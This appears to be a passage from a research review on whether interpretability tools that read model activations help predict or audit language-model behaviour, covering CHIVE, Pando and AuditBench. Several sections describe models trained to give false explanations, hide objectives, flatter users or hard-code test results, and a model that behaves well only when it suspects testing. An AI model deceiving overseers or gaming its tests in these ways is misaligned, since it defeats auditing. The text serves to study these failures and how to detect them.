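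A perfect reconstruction of this kind would be enough to predict the effects of some interventions but not others. In both versions of the one-unit network above, ablating the unit gives an output of zero. But adding 1 to the unit's activation raises the output by 1 in the original and by 0.5 in the rescaled version. Training also affects the two versions differently. For x = 3, a target of 0 and a step size of 0.01, one gradient step lowers the output from 1 to about 0.89 in the original and 0.94 in the rescaled version. Someone who had recovered the network only up to rescaling could predict the effect of every such ablation, but would need to know the unit's scale to predict the effect of the training step.

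*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) reports that, in practice, training a new network of the right size to imitate the outputs usually fails to recover the original weights. It proposes training larger networks and then grouping their units, but leaves open which queries are most informative and how many are enough. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which outputs on only part of the input space determine the weights. An outsider could more realistically observe those outputs than outputs on the whole input space.

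Language models are more complicated than these networks, and companies often return sampled words instead of exact probabilities. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on ordinary paid access to two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and extracted the weights of their final layers, up to symmetries.

### What equal outputs imply about a language model's last layer

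The last layer is the easiest part of a language model to infer from its outputs, because everything the model has computed must pass through it to affect them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two models that give the same score to every token on every input. Each model computes these scores by multiplying a final vector γ of d numbers by a readout matrix Λ, which has one row for each token. The scores determine the token probabilities.

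Their theorem requires the final vectors to have the same length d in both models, and the vectors that one of the models produces across all inputs to span the full d-dimensional space. Both readout matrices must have rank d, which means that any change in the final vector alters some score. Under these conditions, a single invertible matrix M converts every final vector of one model into the corresponding vector of the other. Equal scores give Λ\*γ\* = Λγ, and because Λ\* has rank d, this equation can be solved for γ\*. If the readout also adds a constant to each token's score, the conversion may include a fixed shift, which makes it an affine map.

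This substantially constrains what two equivalent models can look like inside. An engineer who knows M can translate any edit to the last layer of one model into an exact counterpart in the other. Without M, the engineer can't predict what adding 1 to the seventh number of the final vector will do, because that number may represent something different in each model.

Networks A and B don't meet the conditions, because their two hidden units are always equal, so the hidden vectors lie on a line, and they have only one output for the two units. A real language model is more likely to meet the conditions, since it has many more tokens than dimensions. But the theorem covers only the last layer. Lee and Kondor note that representations in the middle of a network may follow weaker or only approximate rules, and researchers often make their edits there. For example, the swap of *Texas* for *California*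 in Gemma-3-4B took place at layer 21 of 34.

Real models also never agree exactly. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which the difference between the final vectors, after conversion, is at most the difference between the scores divided by a number that measures how strongly the readout responds to the direction that affects it least. If that number is 1, a typical difference of 0.1 in the scores allows a difference of at most 0.1 in the vectors. If it is 0.01, the limit rises to 10, so the guarantee is of little use.

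Close probabilities are a weaker condition than close scores. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that, in a family of models that includes language models, two models' output distributions can be extremely close by the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their representations remain dissimilar. This is compatible with Lee and Kondor's result, because very unlikely tokens hardly affect that measure. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million changes its score by about 6.9, but affects the model's text so rarely that a predictor who sees only samples would almost never notice.

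Models that are far from equivalent can still have much in common. Lee and Kondor trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect properties of text in the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. They then transferred the probes to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, by aligning the two models' activations on unlabelled text. The sentiment probe worked almost as well on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.972 compared with 0.975 on Qwen, but the probe for jailbreak attempts fell from 0.974 to 0.669. On a network with random weights, most of the transferred probes did little better than chance. Some of what researchers learn about one model's internals may therefore carry over to another. But these probes only read activations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same edit would have the same effect in both models.

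### Do networks trained in practice differ inside?

Anyone who forecasts the effect of an internal edit from outputs alone has to assume something about which of the equivalent networks training tends to produce. If training nearly always produced the same one, the possibility of others would matter little. Examples like A and B don't show whether it does, because their designers choose the weights by hand.

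Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether a network's early training has a lasting effect on its internals. The study trained 20 pairs of small image-recognition networks on handwritten digits. The two networks in a pair started with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other trained on 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen pairs matched within 10,000 updates.

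He compared their internals with centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in the other. On his scale, 0 means perfect agreement in the two layers he examined, and the matched pairs averaged 0.139. More training didn't remove the difference. In a separate run of five pairs, the average was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, though with so few pairs the increase may be due to chance. The difference also appeared when both networks were trained on all ten digits from the start and differed only in whether they were trained on upright or rotated images first.

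The matched networks didn't behave identically, which weakens this evidence. They gave different answers on 3.06% of images, which is a lot for networks that are nearly always right. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates across all 20 pairs were about 1.40% for one training order and 1.52% for the other, and the answers differed on 2.74% of images. If all these figures cover the same images, the networks could have disagreed on at most 2.91%, so they hardly ever made the same mistake. Although they were about equally accurate, one network's answers would have been a poor predictor of the other's errors. Some of the internal difference may simply accompany this difference in behaviour.

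Some of it may also be irrelevant to the outputs. The last hidden layer has 128 units but feeds only ten outputs, so its activity could change along at least 118 independent directions without changing the outputs. Lee and Kondor's condition on the readout fails in this case.

Mutlu didn't ablate or steer the networks, so we don't know from his experiment how differently they would have responded. The closest he came was to freeze each network and train a new classifier on its last hidden layer. The networks that had learned the low digits first had an advantage of 0.58 percentage points with 50 labelled images per digit, and 0.09 points with 500. Fitting a new classifier to a frozen layer is a mild form of further training, and experiments that retrain whole language models are a more direct test.

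## Does reading a model's activations help to predict the effect of a changed prompt?

A model's activations record what it computed while writing its response, so reading them might help to predict how it would have responded to a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on more than a thousand prompt edits, and found that three tools for reading activations did not improve on predictions made from the transcript alone.

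### Finding causes by experiment

The edits came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in a model and changes prompts to search for the cause. Its four steps are sample, screen, investigate and verify. CHIVE found the mistake about `randomNum`, among other behaviours.

In the sampling step, the target model writes 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts. About nine in ten of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

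Claude Opus 4.6 then reads all 30 responses to a prompt together and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. Behaviours rated 3 or higher go on to the next step if they occur in at least 30% of the responses, since rarer ones are hard to tell from noise. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single response. For `randomNum`, the question was whether the response treats `max` as the top of the range. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation so the rates are comparable.

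An Opus agent edits the prompt and draws 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question about each one. The agent does this 10 to 15 times, trying both to confirm its own explanation and to refute rival ones. Renaming either parameter of `randomNum` alone worked almost as well as renaming both, so the mistake depends on the two names appearing together. The rest of the animation script did not matter.

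Finally, a judge model checks that each edit changed what the agent said it changed, and that the experiments isolate the proposed cause. Only investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 over five judgements are kept. One investigation costs about $1.90 in model fees.

CHIVE also produces a written explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these to be incomplete or partly wrong. They test the tools using only the measured effects of the edits.

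### From experiments to test questions

Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits that fall in between are left out, which is sensible because two sets of 30 responses can easily differ by 10 points through chance alone. The rule would sort the `randomNum` experiments like this:

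| Edit | Wrong range, out of 30 | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | | |
| Rename to `a` and `b` | 1 | −83 | True |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 2 | −80 | True |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 5 | −70 | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 13 | −43 | Left out |
| Rename to `upper` and `lower` | 17 | −30 | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining the arithmetic | 22 | −13 | False |
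| Remove the rest of the script | 28 | +7 | False |

Each investigation yields at most two true and two false claims. The false ones are hard to dismiss because the agent thought they were promising enough to test. For instance, a comment explaining the arithmetic barely helped, though many people would probably expect it to fix the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues then filtered out claims about behaviours with only a vague cause, such as a story's main character changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial rewording. They also removed edits whose effects they could not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims remained, 682 true and 612 false.

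### Three tools for reading activations

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had no other information. In the other conditions it could also call one tool up to five times, and that tool could read the target model's activations but not change them.

One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into parts that people can label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers train a network to convert activations into a code and rebuild them from it, with a penalty if too many units of the code are active at once. This produces a large dictionary of directions, called features, and each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The training doesn't require a feature to mean anything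 to a person. Afterwards, a person or, often, another language model labels each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. At the token `max`, the tool might return labels such as "upper limits" and "function parameters". In each call, the predictor could choose up to 32 tokens and see the labels of the 15 most active features at each.

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, uses an English description in place of the code. It has two language models, both adapted from the target. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from the description alone. Both models first learn from text summaries written by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor estimate the original activation more accurately. The predictor could again choose up to 32 tokens per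 call, and received a description for each.

The last tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Its training uses questions with known answers, such as whether a text is positive or which words came before a given token. The predictor selected a passage of the transcript and could ask the oracle anything about the activations there.

All three kinds of tool had previously helped auditors uncover behaviours that researchers had planted in models, so they were reasonable candidates for this test.

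### The forecasts did not improve

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro as predictors, partly in case Opus had an unfair advantage on behaviours that another Opus model had found. These are the AUROC scores for Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
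| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The transcript alone was quite informative, and no predictor did better with a tool than without one. Most differences were negligible, but Gemini did much worse with the NLA and somewhat worse with the sparse autoencoder.

Opus's accuracy changed with the NLA in a way that its AUROC does not show. It fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims. Given the mix of claims, overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

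The result held across many variations. Karvonen and colleagues allowed 2, 5 or 10 tool calls per claim and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call. Opus's AUROC stayed between 0.012 below the baseline and 0.004 above it, and none of these differences was statistically significant. On short transcripts they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so it couldn't miss the important ones, but this didn't help either. They also rewrote the predictor's instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool.

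The tools also did not improve predictions on the unfiltered claims or with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, the transcript-only score rose to 0.87, probably because the predictor could read the reasoning. The tools still did not help, even on the harder claims where the predictor was unsure from the transcript alone.

### What the tools' outputs contained

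The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues took 479 claims whose edits had changed the behaviour, and used Opus 4.8 to search the descriptions for an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of the claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcript, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%.

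A second AI judge found at least one vaguer clue for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. The clues alone predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so the clues mostly repeated information already in the transcript. For `randomNum`, the NLA produced the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Karvonen and colleagues note that this pointed the predictor towards the parameter names, but a reader of the script could have suspected the names anyway.

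Sometimes an NLA improved the prediction. In one of the earlier trial runs, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must answer in natural language. From the transcript, it estimated a probability of 0.50. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.25. The edit did not change Gemma's recommendation.

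In another trial, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had produced a celebrity's name from memory, and lowered its probability that the edit would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32.

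In the main test, when a tool led Opus to change its answer, the new answer was usually "no effect". This happened in more than 80% of the changes that followed use of the NLA. Opus may have treated a tool's failure to show a cause as evidence that there was none. A commenter on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* asked whether the tools did more harm by suggesting wrong causes or by missing the right ones. The shift toward "no effect" doesn't settle this, because a wrong suggestion can also lead to that answer, as it did in the Twitch case.

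### Is the causal information in the activations at all?

Activations from a single run may not contain the information the predictor needs, just as the hidden values of networks A and B didn't show which unit the output depended on. Gemma's activations might represent both the parameter names and a range from 2 to 9 without showing whether the range depends on the names.

An experiment from November 2026 gives this idea some support. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, it might have made the same mistake without the square, so Bazzani and Mossing removed the square to check. They then asked a judge to use the NLA's description of the activation at that square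 to work out whether the square had misled Qwen.

They improved the NLA by giving it activations from 28 layers instead of one, adding information from earlier tokens and rewarding it for true statements. It got better at most of their tasks, but not at predicting the effect of a changed prompt. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and that the original NLA may already have extracted what there was. They tested only NLAs on one small model, so a different kind of tool might find more.

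Research that changes activations has had more success in locating causes. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models accounts of moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one, a DeepSeek model, from 72.3% to 62.5%, but they found it openly acknowledged in only 113 of 500 responses. They trained a small module to edit the activations to make the model behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed, and used it to find where the edits mattered most. They then tested those locations by patching, replacing activations from one run with activations from another.

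A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the wording of the question and through filler such as line breaks and punctuation. A predictor choosing a few tokens to inspect might well skip these. But Im and colleagues ran the model both with and without the suggestion and altered its activations. CHIVE's predictors could do neither. The result is good evidence that activations carry the influence of a prompt, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise that influence by reading the activations from a single run.

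### Are the tools or the predictors at fault?

Another reason the causal statements are missing is how researchers train NLAs. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor needs a description that identifies an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the truth of the second half doesn't affect the reward.

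*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a version of this on a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The correct description of an activation matched it better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed single claims in the correct descriptions, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original descriptions matched the activation better than these false versions only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing in a sample of 35 conversations.

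NLA descriptions also mix real information with a lot of invention. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the NLA that Anthropic released for Gemma-3-27B, which Karvonen and colleagues used. The source text contradicted or did not support 76.3% of the NLA's assertions. Yet a judge given only the descriptions picked the text's real continuation from ten options 98.2% of the time. A predictor can check statements about the text against the transcript, but it can't check statements about the model's reasons this way.

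The predictors may have used the tools poorly, which is harder to rule out, although the three predictors and the night of optimisation make it less likely. A general bias towards "no effect" can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every probability equally would leave AUROC unchanged. Opus's AUROC should still have risen if the tools had helped it to separate true claims from false ones.

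The predictors may also have been too good at reading transcripts to benefit from the tools. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of essay writers, the period in which books were written and the age of bloggers. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the texts. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the texts alone, which left less for an NLA to add. All of the predictors in the CHIVE test were far more capable than the models they studied. An auditor of a frontier model won't have that advantage, so the tools might be more useful there, although nobody has shown this with CHIVE's claims.

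### How far the result reaches

Denamganaï shows formally that reading activations as well as the transcript can improve predictions only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. The transcript doesn't seem to settle CHIVE's claims, since the best transcript-only score was well short of perfect. But the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompts. Karvonen and colleagues don't know the highest achievable score, so it is unclear how much the tools could have helped.

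The test also covers only part of what researchers can do with internals. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching, and they didn't test methods that trace a computation through the model's weights. They suggest that recovering causal relations may require this kind of tracing. Another possibility is to train the existing tools on CHIVE's own data.

The choice of behaviours probably favoured the transcript. Most were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. The test also included only causes that Opus 4.6 had proposed while reading prompts and responses, and that it could change by editing the prompt. This largely excluded causes that nobody would suspect from the text.

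Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, called it a fair test in a comment on the forum version and said the result lowered his opinion of the tools. He had thought they could help with cases like Qwen3-8B's choice of a show from a list. With *Phineas and Ferb* listed first, the model picked it in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its written reasoning. With the show listed last, the model picked it only 4 times. In principle, a tool could have flagged the show's position as unusually important to the model.

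But Marks was more hopeful about cases where behavioural experiments are difficult. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. Or a model might knowingly give an answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

Researchers can check a prediction about one of CHIVE's edits by running the edit, so the test is a stand-in for questions that nobody can check. Karvonen and colleagues think that failure on the checkable questions is a bad sign for the others. Anthropic's published safety assessments, for instance, have used tools that read activations to support the statement that a model regarded its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without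 regarding this as legitimate, which is a claim about cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such claims as suggestive and, ideally, confirming them by experiment. They also recommend stating how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

Some researchers defend these tools as sources of hypotheses to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated responses. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the published cases, and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tools may still be useful for scanning many transcripts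 for signs of something unusual, a use CHIVE didn't test.

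## Do internals help when a model gives no explanation or a false one?

Many researchers want to look inside models because a model's own account of its behaviour may be missing or false. In CHIVE's test of natural behaviours, tools for reading activations didn't improve forecasts, but the test didn't vary how truthfully the models explained themselves. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden rules, and taught some to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely and some to give no explanation. When explanations were missing or false, the best tool for examining internals raised a predictor's accuracy by about four percentage points. When explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well.

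### Models with a known rule

Each Pando model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each question lists ten facts, called fields. Five have two possible values, such as "new" and "used", and five are numbers. The answer comes from a decision tree, a series of tests on one to four of these fields in which each result determines the next test.

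For each model, Zhong and colleagues generated a random tree and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples of it. They kept only models that were right on more than 95% of new cases. They trained 20 models for each combination of three topics, four tree depths and three kinds of explanation, 720 in total.

In Zhong and colleagues' illustration, one path through a decision tree leads to "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. The model therefore answers yes to a request with low oversight, no logging and a risk score of 90. A model trained to give true explanations cites those three conditions, while one trained to give false explanations says that the user is unauthorised, the request's complexity is above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50. All three statements are true of this request, so nobody could spot the false explanation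 from this case alone. But the false reasons come from a second, unrelated tree, so over many cases the same reason will sometimes accompany a yes and sometimes a no.

The predictor sees ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those same cases. GPT-5.1 uses these to write a hypothesis about the rule the model follows, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases. To get an explanation, the researchers start the model's response with its answer and the word "because", then have it generate ten more tokens.

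### How much could a tool add?

Denamganaï showed that activations can improve predictions only where the transcript leaves a question open. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the improvement. Call the ten labelled cases D, the model's explanation V, the tool's output W, a new case X and the model's answer to it Y. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the new case and whatever stands in the brackets. Then:

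Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, W reduces uncertainty about the answer Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance of its probability from one half. Learning W can increase that distance by at most the amount it moves the probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the average movement in terms of the information that W carries.

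Suppose D and V leave the chance of a yes at 50%, and W moves it to 60% or 40%, equally often. Accuracy then rises 10 points, from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is about 0.020 in natural-logarithm units, so the bound is also about 10 points. But a tool can carry new information without raising accuracy. Suppose D and V put the chance of a yes at 90%, and W moves it to 80% or 100%. The information is larger, about 0.075, and the bound is 19 points, but accuracy stays at 90% because the best guess is still yes.

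Zhong and colleagues use the bound to explain what they call the elicitation confounder. Auditors in a study may do better with a white-box tool than without it only because those without it didn't ask the model questions that could have revealed the same facts. This can make the tool appear to reveal something hidden.

### What the predictors got right

This table gives the percentage of new cases predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

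| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
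| Search over decision trees, no internals | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The middle column shows the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching adds 6.4 points over a baseline of examples alone, but a predictor that read the model's explanation did slightly better without using any internals.

The bound concerns adding a tool to an explanation the predictor already has, but in the main experiment the predictor with relevance patching never saw the explanation. This comparison therefore shows that asking the model for an explanation was a good substitute for the tool, but not whether the tool would have added anything to a true explanation. The predictor still made many errors when given true explanations, probably in part because each one describes a single path through the tree and the predictor saw only ten tokens of each explanation.

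False explanations lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with examples alone. GPT-5.1 could check each explanation against ten real decisions, which may have limited the harm. It still seems to have been somewhat misled, because the rules it wrote named fields from the false explanation more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%).

The last row of the table comes from a simple program. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with any of the ten labelled cases, and lets the rest vote. With false explanations it reached 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. Averaged over the three columns, the program scored about three points higher than GPT-5.1 with examples alone, and relevance patching scored about five points higher. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped more than half as much as the best access to internals.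 The program's gain also means that GPT-5.1 had not inferred everything it could from the ten cases, so some of a tool's uplift might come from drawing attention to patterns already in the transcript. However, an auditor of a real model seldom knows the form of its rule, so can't count on this advantage.

Relevance patching was better at finding which fields mattered than at predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each predicted rule with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong fields. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But for trees of depth 4, it predicted only 60.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 57.2% for examples alone. A predictor that knows the price matters must still work out whether the cutoff is $30,000 or $60,000, and a tree of that depth contains 15 tests. Relevance patching helped most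 when examples were scarce. With three cases instead of ten, its lead grew to about ten points where explanations were missing or false.

Single audits were also much less reliable than the averages. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) ran the relevance patching predictor five times on one model with a depth-3 rule. The predictor proposed a different kind of rule on almost every run, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a model with a simple rule, to buy cars from 2010 or earlier, it was right every time.

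### Why gradients helped

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. For each word of the input, Zhong and colleagues calculated how strongly the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" responded to small changes in that word's vector, then added up the results for each field. This calculation runs backwards through the model using its weights, so it can distinguish networks A and B. Their activations are identical, but the gradient of the output with respect to u is 0.5 in A and 1 in B.

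Relevance patching refines this idea. Ordinary patching, which swaps in activations from another run, is reliable but slow because it tests each component separately. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) point out in *RelP* that gradients are often noisy in deep networks. Their relevance patching keeps the same procedure but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output's score among the parts that contributed to it.

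Suppose a layer divides a number by its absolute value, so that 4 becomes 1 and −4 becomes −1. Language models contain layers that rescale vectors in a similar way. Replacing 4 with −4 changes the output by −2. Attribution patching predicts no change, because it uses the gradient at 4, which is zero (4.1 also becomes 1). Relevance patching treats the divisor as fixed at 4, so it divides the input's change of −8 by 4 and correctly predicts −2.

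One test on GPT-2 Large compared how well attribution patching and relevance patching estimate the effects of one type of component on a task about who receives an object. The estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, while those from relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Pando uses the modified backward pass on one input at a time to score that input's fields.

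In one example, the input described a used BMW, and the model's rule was to buy any used car. Relevance patching scored condition highest (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80). One version of the sparse autoencoder returned labels such as "describing condition", but also "references to the BMW brand and its products" and "certain model year". These labels correctly describe the car, but they don't show whether a feature affects the decision or is active only because the input mentions the brand.

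Zhong and colleagues measured, across 80 car-buying models, how much of the variation in each tool's field scores depended on which field it was and how much on whether the model's rule used that field. For relevance patching, use in the rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation beyond what the field's identity and value explained. For plain gradients, it explained a further 19.0%. For the logit lens, which converts activations at each layer into likely next words, the field's identity explained 46.8% and its use in the rule only 2.3%. The sparse autoencoders' scores also contained almost no information about the rule.

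The logit lens can work well when the secret is a word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", the lens gave it a high probability in several layers, although the model never wrote it. The lens is less suited to a rule such as "buy if used", because the rule relates an input to an answer, and a list of likely words shows that relation poorly.

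Circuit tracing is meant to show how features affect one another and the answer, so its failure is more surprising. The traces were so large that the researchers had to filter them and cut them to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 may not have been able to use them. The feature dictionaries also came from the original Gemma and might have fitted the fine-tuned models poorly. Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing general text into the training, but tools other than gradients still gave no reliable benefit.

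They also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better predictor. The agent tested 78 versions and discarded attempts based on autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states. The final version, which still used relevance patching, was one or two points more accurate than relevance patching alone.

The gain from gradients depends on the rules of the test, which did not let the predictor choose which cases to see. An auditor who could submit new cases might change only "used" to "new" and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues used such edits to establish which fields each model depended on, varying one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed. Gradients supplied some of the same information without extra queries, which is useful when queries are expensive or risky. But this doesn't show that the information was available only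 inside the model.

### Audits of planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask people or AI agents to find it. The players have to identify the behaviour rather than forecast particular answers, but once they know it, they can use it to forecast many answers.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective in a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Training had taught the model to exploit the system that scored its responses. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful teams examined features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed.

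AuditBench makes the comparison easier to repeat by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

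With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied passages of text for the target to continue. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse.

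This looks a lot like the elicitation confounder. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with better prompting tools. The autoencoder gave a large uplift over chat alone, but not over the better prompting tools.

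The investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a low audit score can result from a poor investigator as well as from an uninformative tool.

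### Does planting a behaviour make it too easy to find?

Training a model on a narrow set of examples may leave traces in its activations that ordinary training doesn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. They fed both versions random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the difference to the activations of a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model answered with "a cozy cat coffee".

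An AI agent given these differences and five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. But broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that planted behaviours may be a poor stand-in for those that arise in normal development. They suspect that overfitting causes the traces, and found that mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of them.

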